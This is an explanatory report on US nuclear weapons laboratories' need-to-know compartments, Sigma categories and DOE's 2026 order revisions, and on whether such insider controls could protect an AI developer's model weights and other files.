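# Need-to-Know Compartments and Two-Person Rules for Nuclear Weapons Data, and Whether They Suit AI Model Weights

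## Nuclear weapons data, access controls and AI model files

Need-to-know compartments and two-person rules are security controls against insiders, people with legitimate access who could misuse it. Even people with the right clearance need separate approval to see the information in a compartment. A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive act alone. The US nuclear weapons laboratories use both. Companies that train large AI models have a related problem. Their most valuable product is a set of computer files, many employees work close to those files, and an unauthorized person who obtains a single copy has most of what the company paid to make.

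### The laboratories

Three laboratories design US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers most of the other parts, including the firing systems and the devices that prevent unauthorized use.

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. The laboratories instead judge the weapons' condition with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and records of old underground tests, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Much of what the laboratories guard is therefore software and data that their scientists need for everyday work, which makes the comparison with AI developers more reasonable than it first sounds.

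The government owns the laboratories, but companies run them. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS) runs Sandia. The companies work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE). NNSA oversees about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites, according to GAO. It grades the contractors every year and ties part of their pay to the grade. NTESS earned 92 percent of the available fee in fiscal year 2025, according to NNSA's *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). The security rules also apply to these companies through their contracts.

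### Restricted Data and the clearances that go with it

Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the wartime secrecy. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, it was the first US statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. Congress replaced the act in 1954. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) attributes the change mainly to American industry's need for more of the information to build power reactors.

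The eCFR's *Title 10*, the online edition of the federal energy regulations, defines Restricted Data broadly, as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The rules cover information in any form, including spoken remarks as well as blueprints. New information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until DOE's director of classification decides, whereas ordinary national security information stays unclassified until an official classifies it. Sinkula warns document reviewers at Los Alamos that combining two harmless facts in a particular way can produce a classified one.

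In the Atomic Energy Act, now part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress directed the government to control Restricted Data for the sake of defense but also, in the same section, to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that scientific and industrial progress needs.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. DOE and the Pentagon move information into this category when they jointly decide that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons and that the military can protect it adequately as defense information. Troops who handle warheads need to know some things about them. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) lists weapon yields, deployment locations and stockpile quantities as examples of Formerly Restricted Data.

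Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information (CNWDI) is the Pentagon's label for Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data that reveals how a bomb or warhead works or how its nuclear components are designed. It excludes information about arming and firing systems and about the parts that military personnel routinely set, test or replace.

Information in each of these categories also has a classification level. Officials mark it Top Secret if its release could do exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Confidential if release would pose an undue risk to defense. DOE issues two main kinds of clearance. A Q clearance makes its holder eligible for Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, but covers Formerly Restricted Data up to Secret. People from other agencies may qualify with a Top Secret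 or Secret clearance plus a "read-in", a briefing on the special rules for nuclear information.

DOE rewrote its rules on 5 August 2026. Order 452.8A, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), replaced a version from 2011. It covers nuclear weapon data, the part of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data that concerns weapons, and it matches each kind of data to the clearances that can qualify a reader (RD and FRD stand for the two categories):

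| Data | Q | L | Top Secret, read-in and CNWDI briefing | Top Secret and read-in | Secret and read-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential FRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential RD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret FRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret RD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret RD with CNWDI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Top Secret FRD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
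| Top Secret RD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top Secret RD with CNWDI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Someone with a Top Secret clearance and a read-in can qualify for Top Secret Restricted Data but still be denied design information two rows higher in the table, at the Secret level, because they lack one more briefing. The Q column, by contrast, has a Yes in every row, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that a Q holder may open anything.

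Access requires both the clearance in the table and a need to know. The Department of Energy (DOE) defines need to know as a determination that a person requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. Unlike a clearance, it applies to a particular piece of information, so a Q holder who designs detonators is not entitled to see a file about something else. DOE groups a few especially sensitive subjects into numbered Sigma categories, which have further access rules. The order also bars nuclear weapon data from any computer network whose controls cannot enforce all of these requirements, including need to know for the particular information a user opens.

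Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), nobody gets access to classified information solely because of an office, a position or a clearance. Members of Congress and federal judges are eligible for access at every level from the day they take office, without a background investigation, but they must still meet the need-to-know test each time. Managers may not seek clearances for staff just to have a pool of cleared people ready. Under the Department of Energy's *Classified Matter Protection and Control* (2021), an employee holding a document may share it only if the person asking has both the right clearance and a need to know.

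### Four controls that people confuse

Discussions of insider security often run together compartments, two-person rules, two-party approval and separation of duties. They work differently and they fail differently.

A compartment reduces the number of people who can access a piece of information. For example, when a law firm represents two competing clients and walls off their files, a partner on one client's case cannot open the other's papers, however senior that partner is. This limits how many people could leak the information, but it does not stop someone who has access from leaking it.

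A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for an act, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. Two shop employees follow such a rule when they count the day's cash together. Detection is harder to ensure than presence, because an employee who is looking at a phone, or who never learned how to do the count, can be at the table and still miss a mistake.

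Two-party approval is a software control under which one person's request takes effect only after a second person approves it. In business banking, for example, one employee enters a wire transfer and a colleague releases it, possibly hours later and from another city. The colleague sees only a description of the transfer, so an improper one can go through if the description is false or if the colleague has stopped checking carefully after approving many others that morning.

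Separation of duties splits a process so that no single job includes all the powers needed to commit fraud. A company might let one clerk add new suppliers to its books and another clerk pay them. This protects the company even if nobody reviews individual payments, because a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice to get paid.

Real procedures mix these controls. At Los Alamos, Sinkula writes, a classified document loses its classification only after two independent reviews. A trained reviewer from the author's own field may do one, but an analyst in the laboratory's Classification Office must do the other, and the document stays locked up until both have finished. This is two-party approval (on paper or in software) with some separation of duties, since the author's colleagues cannot do the second review. It is not a two-person rule, because the reviewers never need to be in the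 same room.

If two technicians who watch each other assemble a weapon make fewer mistakes, that supports having two people watch similar tasks. It gives much weaker support for having an engineer approve a colleague's request to copy a file.

### What an AI developer might lock up

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and the code to run them can use the model without repeating the training. Each weight commonly takes two bytes, so Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024 and which has 405 billion weights, fills about 810 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights would fill two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. In a normal week, most use of the weights is by the servers that load them to answer customers. Most employees who use the model all day never touch the file, because they send text to a server and read the reply.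 Those who need the weights themselves include engineers who deploy them, researchers who train the model further, and safety researchers who study its internal workings.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, often with the optimizer data that the training program needs to resume where it stopped. This extra data makes a checkpoint much bigger than the finished model. In one common arrangement, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights, so a run that keeps a hundred of them fills 1.4 petabytes. Training engineers go back to checkpoints when hardware fails, and researchers load them to see how an ability or unwanted behavior developed. Checkpoints complicate security because a late one can be nearly as good as the finished model, and there are many more copies to protect.

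Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Meta trained its Llama model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes of text per token, that is about 60 terabytes. Data engineers constantly filter and remix this material, and researchers search it to find where a model learned something. The data could be stolen, and an insider who secretly alters it can change what the model learns.

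Training code is tiny by comparison. A million lines at 40 characters each come to 40 megabytes, small enough to email. It is also the most widely accessed, because research engineers read and change it every day, and one team's changes often break or improve another team's work.

Algorithmic secrets are the methods and findings that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. A finding that took months and a great deal of computing may fit in one sentence ("this setting works better above a certain scale"), which anyone who hears it can remember. Of everything on this list, these secrets are the closest to what the Atomic Energy Act was written to protect, which is knowledge in any form. Weights are different because no employee can memorize a trillion numbers. A thief has to move a large file, which a computer system can at least in principle detect or block.

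### What counts as crippling

The practical question is whether an AI developer could use these controls to keep an insider from copying or altering model files without severely hindering its own research. Answering it requires evidence on how well the controls work where people already use them, what burdens they impose there, and how far both findings would apply to model files.

It is generally agreed that security can get in the way of the work. On the same day as the new weapon data order, the Department of Energy (DOE) issued *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), in which it promises to remove "unnecessary burdens, delays, and expenses" that impede its national security missions. This is a statement of policy and does not quantify the harm. Judging whether the harm is "crippling" would require a measurable definition of that word.

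The simplest measure is delay per experiment, the time between a researcher's request for access and the start of the work. Its effect depends on how long it is relative to the experiment. Suppose each experiment takes two days and depends on the result of the one before. A ten-minute wait for approval makes almost no difference, but a full-day wait lengthens the cycle to three days, so the researcher finishes a third fewer experiments in a year.

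Duplicated work is harder for a compartmented team to notice, because the team cannot see what other groups have done. Someone with access to both groups' work has to count the experiments that one group repeated after the other had already done them. The count should include failed experiments, since a group that has not heard about a failure will probably repeat it.

Some people also leave, or turn down a job, and give the controls as their reason. The stated reason is essential because a count of departures alone cannot separate the effect of secrecy from those of pay, location and competition from private industry. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Fink, 2025) reports that members of Congress worry about NNSA's ability to hire and keep staff, but any of these factors could cause that problem.

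None of these scales has a natural threshold. A lasting loss of two or three percent of a research group's output looks like an ordinary sacrifice for security. A loss of a third that continued after staff had had some months to get used to the new procedures would cripple a company whose rivals had no such loss. Between those figures, whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how much damage a theft would do and how much less likely the controls make it.

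## The Sigma categories, from the 1980 order to the 2026 revision

The Department of Energy (DOE) has sorted nuclear weapon data into numbered Sigma categories since at least 1980. At first the categories covered almost everything a weapons laboratory does. Order 452.8A, issued on 5 August 2026, left only three narrow categories in force. The orders show which secrets DOE wanted to restrict even among people it had already cleared. An AI developer must likewise decide which files to restrict among its own staff.

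| Sigma | Subject | Created | Abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How thermonuclear weapons work, and their complete designs | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 2 | How fission weapons work, and their complete designs | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 3 | Manufacture and use of weapons, short of revealing the nuclear design | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 4 | Preparations for nuclear tests, and their general purpose and effects | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
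| 5 | Production rates and stockpile quantities | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 9 | General studies not tied to a specific weapon's design | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 10 | Chemistry, metallurgy and processing of weapon materials | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 11 | Laboratory fusion research that reveals weapon data | 1980 or earlier | 2011 |
| 12 | Design of nuclear directed-energy weapons | 1986 | 2011 |
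| 13 | Manufacture and use of nuclear directed-energy weapons | 1986 | 2011 |
| 14 | Vulnerabilities of US weapons to unauthorized use, or to denial of authorized use | Between 1986 and 2010 | In force |
| 15 | Design and function of use control systems | Between 1986 and 2010 | In force |
| 18 | Complete weapon designs and weapon design codes | 2011 | 2026 |
| 20 | Designs for improvised nuclear devices | 2006 or earlier | In force |

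The numbering has gaps, and public sources disagree about some of them. In 2011 the Department of Energy (DOE) listed Sigmas 6, 7 and 8 as "not used". *Sigma Category Definitions*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines Sigma 6 as security design for weapon transport and weapon facilities, and Sigma 7 as the tactics of the guards. FAS drew partly on documents from 1999 and 2000, so DOE may have drafted these two categories and then dropped them. The page also lists Sigma 18 as current, which stopped being true in August 2026.

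### From broad subjects to narrow ones

The first eight categories in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Control of Weapon Data* (Order 5610.2, 1980). Sigmas 1 and 2 held the most sensitive design information. Sigma 3 was a general category for people who built or handled weapons but didn't design them. It included a warhead's outer shape, weight and yield, and techniques for producing its nuclear parts.

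DOE told its offices to release this information only to people with the right clearance and an "absolute need" for it in their official duties. Each office that handled weapon data also had to keep a record of its Secret documents from creation to destruction, including every copy. If a Secret report with Sigma 1 or 2 information went missing, the office had to report the loss in writing immediately and update headquarters every quarter on any developments.

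DOE required a Sigma number only on formal reports, and only for Sigmas 1, 2, 3 and 11. A drawing or worksheet on its own did not count as a report, so it didn't need a number, even though a good drawing could easily be more useful to a spy than the report it illustrated.

In 1986 DOE added Sigmas 12 and 13 for nuclear directed-energy weapons, which would convert energy from a nuclear source into a beam or something similar. According to a note to the change, anyone who needed the full design of such a weapon had to have access to Sigmas 1, 2 and 12, while cleared people who did not need design information would normally get Sigmas 3 and 13. In this case, the categories mainly separated designers from other cleared people, and the boundaries between Sigmas 1, 2 and 12 did little to restrict a designer who needed all three.

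Sigmas 14 and 15 are much more specific. They cover use control, the devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a weapon and block or delay unauthorized use. According to the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), they replaced an earlier category for information that would significantly help an adversary set off a US weapon without authority or stop the United States from using it. Sigma 14 covers ways to bypass use controls or prevent authorized use. Sigma 15 covers how the controls are designed, though not all of that design information is sensitive enough to be included.

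Sigma 20 concerns a different danger, a bomb built without a national weapons program. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) defines an improvised nuclear device as one designed, built or modified outside an official government agency, including US or foreign weapons that an adversary has altered. Sigma 20 covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs and ways of making them, but some improvised devices fall outside it. DOE allows design-related work on such devices only at locations that its Office of Nuclear Threat Science has approved.

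Unlike the old categories, Sigmas 14, 15 and 20 cover information that could do great harm even in a short description, such as a weakness in a lock or an easy way to build a bomb. Most weapons scientists can presumably do their jobs without it. A compartment around such information therefore offers a lot of protection and interrupts few people's work. Neither was true of Sigma 1, since a thermonuclear weapon designer needs to know how thermonuclear weapons work.

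### Sigma 18 and the staff who were presumed to have access

The Department of Energy issued Order 452.8 on 21 July 2011, canceling the 1980 rules. The order abolished all ten broad categories, which the department called obsolete without explaining why, and kept Sigmas 14, 15 and 20. It also created Sigma 18 for information that would help a country or group copy a proven US weapon without nuclear testing or with minimal research of its own.

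Some of this information was complete designs, which for DOE meant the design of either a whole weapon or a single stage. A stage is either the fission primary that starts a thermonuclear explosion or the secondary that the primary sets off. The rest was weapon design codes, the programs that simulate how a weapon explodes. The simplest codes typically treat the device as a perfect sphere and calculate only how conditions change with distance from the center. DOE put these one-dimensional codes in Sigma 18 only if they also modeled the flow of radiation and the nuclear burn. It included two- and three-dimensional codes, which can represent more realistic shapes, whether or not they modeled those processes.

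Complete designs and design codes are the laboratories' closest equivalent to an AI developer's finished weights and training code. They took decades of expensive work to produce, they are mostly computer files, and the people who do the main research use them constantly. Yet DOE restricted them only lightly inside its own organization.

DOE presumed that Q-cleared staff in the nuclear security enterprise (NNSA's offices, the three weapons laboratories, the production plants and the Nevada test site) were authorized for Sigma 18. They did not have to apply for access, and DOE described Sigma 18 as "not a managed program" within the enterprise, but they still had to have a need to know for each design. DOE did require an authorization for each named individual for Sigmas 14, 15 and 20, and the order ruled out admitting a whole division, or all "engineers".

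Access was harder for people outside the enterprise. A Pentagon official who wanted to see a complete design had to submit a request at least 15 working days before the visit. NNSA headquarters decided whether to approve it, the authorization lasted at most a year, and DOE recorded it in a database. DOE also banned Sigma 18 data from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information, although it allowed other Secret weapon data to travel over the network to other agencies without a second layer of encryption.

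Files on a site's approved classified network needed a Sigma 18 marking only once someone printed them or sent them off that network. In effect, Sigma 18 was a compartment for outsiders, but for the laboratories' own staff it was closer to an ordinary need-to-know rule.

### When a set of documents is more sensitive than its parts

Under Sigma 18's compilation rule, a collection of documents that formed a complete design was Sigma 18 even though the individual documents were not. DOE defined a complete design as information on materials, masses, dimensions, contours and specifications detailed enough for someone to copy or construct the weapon.

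Suppose an engineer has four Secret documents on one warhead component: a list of materials, a table of masses, a sheet of dimensions and a drawing of the contours. Together they are enough to build a copy of the component, so a folder containing all four needs a Sigma 18 marking. If the engineer takes only the dimensions to a meeting, that sheet is still Secret but needs no Sigma marking.

This differs from the effect Sinkula described at Los Alamos, where two harmless facts can combine into a classified one. Here every document is already classified, and combining them adds a further restriction. The rule helps research because people who work with one part of a design do not have to follow the rules for the whole.

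Its weakness is that somebody has to notice when a collection becomes complete. That is fairly easy with a folder in a safe. On a computer network, an employee with permission to open each of the four files can collect them over several weeks without any single request looking unusual. Files on the site's network also did not need the marking, so people could not rely on it as a warning.

DOE also let cleared visitors look at classified displays, training models and weapon components without Sigma 18 access. DOE acknowledged in the order that seeing them would be valuable to someone trying to build a bomb, but judged that seeing them did not amount to having the design.

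### The end of Sigma 18

The Department of Energy abolished Sigma 18 after 15 years in Order 452.8A. The order repeats the category's definition so that staff can recognize it on existing documents, but it contains no compilation rule. DOE gave no specific reason for abolishing the category. The most likely one is that Sigma 18 added little inside the enterprise to what clearances and need to know already did.

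The designs and codes are still Restricted Data, at the Secret or Top Secret level, and a reader still needs a qualifying clearance and a need to know. Complete designs also fit the definition of CNWDI, the Pentagon's label for weapon design information, as do codes that reveal how a weapon works. Readers who rely on a Pentagon clearance also need a separate briefing to see CNWDI.

Before a laboratory sends weapon data to someone at the Pentagon or another agency, it must also confirm the person's clearance through an NNSA coordinator. Top Secret weapon data remains "accountable", meaning staff must track each item individually. Most data classified Secret does not need to be tracked this way, so the tracking rules for a Secret design report are looser than in 1980, when every copy went into a log.

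The change is larger for outsiders. Order 452.8A does not require special approval for complete designs or set a one-year limit. Its ban on SIPRNet applies only to Sigma data, which no longer includes designs or codes. Designs and codes could therefore in principle go on that network if its controls meet the need-to-know requirement that applies to all weapon data, though other rules could still keep them off it.

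DOE also tightened some access rules. Under the 2011 order, someone with a Pentagon Secret clearance and a CNWDI briefing could qualify for Secret design information. The 2026 order requires a Top Secret clearance as well as the briefing. Staff of other agencies gained access to less sensitive data. In 2011 a Secret clearance and a nuclear briefing did not qualify them for ordinary Secret Restricted Data, but now they do.

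A document marked "Sigma 18" in 2015 can stay in its safe with the old marking, and a cleared employee can read it there without updating the marking. Before anyone distributes the document, a reviewer must check it for information in the three remaining categories and update its markings.

Nearly all of these protections depend on the judgment of the person who holds the file. A designer who shares a drawing with a friend in another group without asking why the friend wants it breaks the need-to-know rule, and the orders cannot show how often that happens. They also do not give the number of staff who used Sigma 18 information or how often managers refused requests.

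The orders show that DOE considered it acceptable to leave its most complete design information without a special compartment. This is some evidence that an organization need not always put its most valuable files behind its tightest internal barrier. But DOE made this choice for people who had already passed a federal background investigation and worked on classified networks at guarded sites. A company without those protections would take a much bigger risk by doing the same.

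### The rewriting of DOE's directives

Sigma 18 ended during a much larger revision of DOE's internal orders. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reported in June that DOE was reviewing roughly 80 orders under Project Velocity. Mark Davis, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told the county council that the aim was to "accelerate mission delivery". DOE later renamed the project the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. Berkeley Lab (2026), a DOE science laboratory in California, reported that the first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives.

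The official reasons for the revision are general. In a press release of 13 August, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the Department of Energy (DOE) promised to update "outdated and duplicative" requirements so that scientists could spend more time on research. It said that Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others had recommended simpler rules for more than three decades, and that it would maintain rigorous safety and security standards. The release contains no estimate of how much time the old rules took. DOE worked on the revision with laboratory leaders, who are well placed to know which rules waste time but also benefit when rules become less strict.

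The best-documented criticism concerns nuclear safety. In a letter to the energy secretary dated 17 March 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, complained that it could not identify which safety standards it should plan to review that year because DOE had apparently changed how it managed and announced revisions. ExchangeMonitor reported that the board asked for a briefing and urged DOE to keep letting safety experts comment on drafts. The board did not discuss the Sigma categories. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026), which covered the release of the new directives in August, did not mention them either. The end of Sigma 18 seems to have attracted very little public attention.

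Order 470.7, which the Department of Energy issued on the same day as the weapon data order, may matter more for everyday security. It replaces eight security orders, including those on information security, physical protection, guard forces and the control of nuclear material. DOE wanted to get away from "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods", so the new order leaves many details to a security plan that each site writes. The site decides, for example, how to manage locks and keys, build vaults, screen people at entrances and exits, and physically protect classified information.

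The sites must still follow federal regulations, and a designated federal official must approve each plan. Only a federal official can accept a security risk on the government's behalf. An approved plan has the same legal force as a DOE order, so a contractor that violates its own plan can face a civil penalty.

Local plans could make security cheaper and better, since a site that stores plutonium and a site that mainly runs simulations have different problems. But two laboratories may now protect the same kind of design file in different ways. Outsiders also have a harder time judging the rules, because DOE publishes its orders but sites do not normally publish their security plans.

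The new orders are not fully consistent. Order 452.8A names Order 471.6, on information security, as the baseline for protecting weapon data, but Order 470.7, approved by DOE on the same date as 452.8A, supersedes 471.6. An archivist at Livermore who checks 452.8A for the basic requirements for storing a Secret design drawing would therefore be referred to an order that has been replaced. On this subject, 470.7 mostly refers to federal regulations and the site's own plan, so the archivist will probably find the practical answer in Livermore's security plan.

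This looks like a drafting mistake. NNSA initiated the weapon data order, while DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security initiated the other. NNSA's new counterterrorism order has the same problem and cites three orders that DOE superseded that day. Under a note in Order 470.7, the successor to a superseded standard applies, but only for references in 470.7 itself. Still, the sensible reading is that 470.7 is the new baseline for weapon data.

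### Whether the new orders bind the laboratories yet

A laboratory contractor must comply with a new DOE order only once the order is in its contract, and canceling an old order does not remove its requirements from the contract. DOE's counterterrorism order states that old contractor requirements stay in effect until the contract changes. The 2011 weapon data order required its contractor rules to go into every site management contract that involved access to weapon data. A laboratory whose contract still includes those rules therefore still has Sigma 18, regardless of the new order.

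No published contract list shows that Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia has adopted the August orders. A Los Alamos list from the Department of Energy (2026), dated 21 January, includes Order 471.6 and several other security orders that DOE has since superseded.

Earlier Department of Energy (DOE) orders took from a few months to more than a year to enter the Los Alamos contract. DOE's *List of Applicable Directives* (2025) shows that an August 2021 order on physical protection was added three and a half months later. An August 2023 revision of Order 471.6 took almost 11 months. The January 2026 list added a security order that was already 13 months old, and DOE superseded that order less than seven months later. At the same pace, the August 2026 orders would enter the contract between November 2026 and September 2027.

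An order can enter a contract much faster. Fermilab (2026), a particle physics laboratory that does not design weapons, put Order 470.7 into its contract on 18 August, 13 days after DOE approved it. The weapons laboratories have more to rewrite, because their security plans must also cover weapon data and, at some sites, large amounts of nuclear material. DOE's *List of Applicable Directives* (2022) gave Sandia 30 days to carry out a requirement once it entered the laboratory's contract, unless NNSA had approved, or was still considering, a plan with a different schedule.

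## How the laboratories decide who may see weapons data

Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, the categories for use control, have the strictest access rules that DOE has published in detail. To read a report in either category, a person must have a suitable clearance and a need to know for both the category and the particular report.

The Department of Energy describes the tests for general and specific need to know in Order 452.7A, which it issued on 5 August 2026. A person has a general need to know if their duties require Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 information. They can then get an access authorization, which formally approves them by name to see information in that category. A specific need to know concerns a single item. Staff may discuss Sigma 15 information only with people who have an active authorization and need that particular information, and may distribute it only to them.

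Suppose two Sandia engineers both have Sigma 15 authorizations. One designs a locking device for one warhead, and the other tests a different device for another warhead. To read the designer's report, the tester needs both the authorization and a reason connected to their own work. "It might give me ideas" probably doesn't qualify. Researchers do get ideas that way, so the rule probably prevents some useful ones even when every request gets a fast answer.

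The Department of Energy created the Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 categories in June 1994. In a 1999 manual, the department called need to know the "keystone" of access control and explained that having two categories allowed stricter rules for Sigma 14, which covers weapons' vulnerabilities. Staff had to store Sigma 14 documents apart from other papers and track each one. They could keep Sigma 15 documents in a safe with other classified papers and did not have to track them.

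### The site coordinator

An official called the Use Control Site Coordinator approves all Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 authorizations at a site. The coordinator also writes the local procedures and makes sure people follow them. A federal official, the Use Control Program Coordinator, sets policy for the whole government and acts as site coordinator for DOE headquarters and any site that lacks one.

Under the earlier version of the order, which the Department of Energy issued in May 2010, each laboratory contractor nominated its own coordinator and NNSA confirmed the choice in writing. The nominee needed "sufficient stature" in the organization to make the procedures work. The coordinator then decided which of the laboratory's employees could see the data. A local coordinator is more likely than a distant official to know whether an engineer's project involves use control, but also works alongside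 the managers who want their staff approved quickly.

In 2010, DOE let coordinators delegate Sigma 15 approvals in writing but allowed them to name no more than two alternates for Sigma 14. The 2026 order has no such limit. Having few approvers helps keep decisions consistent, though requests can pile up when those people are away.

Under the 1999 manual, even senior officials whose badges gave them unlimited access needed prior approval to see Sigma 14 or 15 information. The 2010 order did let the head of NNSA and several lower-ranking officials grant access verbally in urgent cases and have the program coordinator complete the paperwork afterward.

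### Why authorizations go to named people

The Department of Energy's 2011 order authorizes only named individuals. The department gave no reason for this, but one follows from its definition of need to know, which depends on what a person requires for a task. A division of 200 people might include 30 who work on use control, along with accountants, engineers on other projects and someone who transferred in last week. If the whole division had access to use control data, 170 people would have it without needing it, and every new hire would get it without anybody considering whether they needed it.

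A list of names is also much more useful after a leak than a list of roles such as "engineers". DOE's 2010 order required each site to keep historical lists of authorized staff as well as current ones, so an investigator in 2015 could find out who could see a Sigma 14 report in 2012.

The one exception was that DOE and the Pentagon could agree to give certain military positions continuing access, presumably because officers change posts often and each successor does the same job. The 2026 order does not mention this exception, and it defines an authorization as approval for "a specific individual", so the main rule remains.

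### What the holder of a document must check

The coordinator decides who enters the category, but the person holding a document usually decides who may read it. Sandia National Laboratories' *SEC301*, a course that Q-cleared staff must repeat every two years, teaches that an item's point of contact can grant need to know. The point of contact may be the item's creator, the project lead, a manager or the employee taking the course. Many people at a laboratory therefore make these decisions, and most of them are scientists and engineers with no special role in security.

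Before sharing a Sigma 15 report, the holder must confirm that the recipient has a suitable clearance, an active Sigma 15 authorization and a need for that report. The clearance is usually the easiest to check because it appears on the recipient's badge. However, some Sandia employees have interim clearances or temporary upgrades that limit what they may see. Their badges do not show these limits, so Sandia relies on the employees to tell their colleagues before classified work begins.

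The same checks apply to conversations and storage. The host of a meeting must confirm that everyone in the room qualifies. Everyone who knows the combination to a safe containing Sigma 15 papers must have a Sigma 15 authorization, even if they use the safe only for other things.

Under the 2010 order, if an employee accidentally showed Sigma 15 information to a Q-cleared colleague who lacked the authorization, the site coordinator decided whether to report it as a security incident. A coordinator who did not report it wrote a memorandum for the files, which the site kept for at least two years for Secret information and seven for Top Secret. This was a reasonable way to treat small errors among people who had all passed the same background investigation, and it may have made employees more willing to admit them. However, the laboratories' official incident counts from those years probably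 leave out some need-to-know violations as a result.

### What DOE changed in 2026

The 2026 order is eight pages long, down from dozens in the 2010 version. The Department of Energy labeled a 2020 revision an administrative change, so the 2010 text is a fair guide to the rules that applied until August 2026. As with Sigma 18, a laboratory must still follow the earlier rules until its contract changes.

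| Control | 2010 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets authorization | Named individuals, with an exception for some military positions | Kept for individuals; exception not mentioned |
| Who approves it at a site | Site coordinator | Kept |
| How long it lasts | At most one year, renewable | Limit dropped |
| Training | Before first access, then at least every two years | Schedule dropped; the 2026 weapon data order requires "sufficient" training |
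| Lists of authorized staff | Current and historical | Not mentioned; sites must still document each approval |
| Inventory of Sigma 14 items | Every year, with totals sent to NNSA | Dropped; individual tracking required only for Top Secret |
| Counterintelligence evaluation | Required, including random polygraphs | Left to federal regulations |
| Networks for Sigma 14 | NNSA had to accredit each one specifically | Left mainly to site security plans |
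| Missing Sigma 14 items | Report to NNSA within an hour of declaring an incident | Deadline dropped |
| Storage of Sigma 15 | Could be mixed with other classified papers | Tightened; must be separated within the safe |

The one-year limit mattered because access ended unless someone renewed it. An engineer who moved to another project and forgot about the authorization would lose it within a year. Without an expiry date, the engineer keeps it until somebody notices. Sites can still set their own limit. Under the 2026 weapon data order, the Department of Energy requires them to confirm that people with access have a valid need to know, but does not specify how often.

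For the annual inventory, each site counted its Sigma 14 documents and other items as of 30 September and sent NNSA the total by 30 November, along with the number added and removed during the year. A site that started with 400 items, added 30 and removed 20 should have had 410. If it counted 409, something was missing. The inventory could reveal a lost document or drive, but not a copied file or a photograph of a page, because the original would still be there.

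Sandia's course describes such a system. Staff put a barcode on each Sigma 14 item and record its exact location in a database, and a trained administrator helps with the annual count. The laboratory could keep doing this under its own security plan, although the new order does not require it.

Polygraphs are the clearest case of a requirement that is no longer in DOE's order but remains in federal regulations. The 2010 order required counterintelligence evaluations, which look for possible ties to foreign intelligence services, for everyone with Sigma 14 or 15 access, and anyone who refused one lost that access. The 2026 order only lists the relevant regulation among its references. The Code of Federal Regulations still covers employees with "regular and routine access" to this information, which may exclude someone who reads one report a year. It also covers designated administrators of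 classified computer systems, which is sensible because an administrator may be able to open files without asking their owners. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) also require evaluations of applicants for certain high-risk positions, and of the people in them every five years.

It is hard to judge whether the old rules were too burdensome. The Department of Energy's *CM, Certification for DOE O 452.7* (2015) reports that a review found no undue burden from costs, overly prescriptive requirements or excessive reporting. In 2026, DOE removed much of the prescriptive detail and the main reporting requirement. Neither the 2015 notice nor the 2026 order gives figures on time or money, so it is unclear whether the burden had grown or DOE had changed its mind about how much was acceptable.

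### Need to know on the classified networks

A person holding a paper report can question a colleague who asks for it, but a computer has to apply a decision about access that someone made earlier. DOE's weapon data order does not explain how networks should apply such decisions to each item a user opens.

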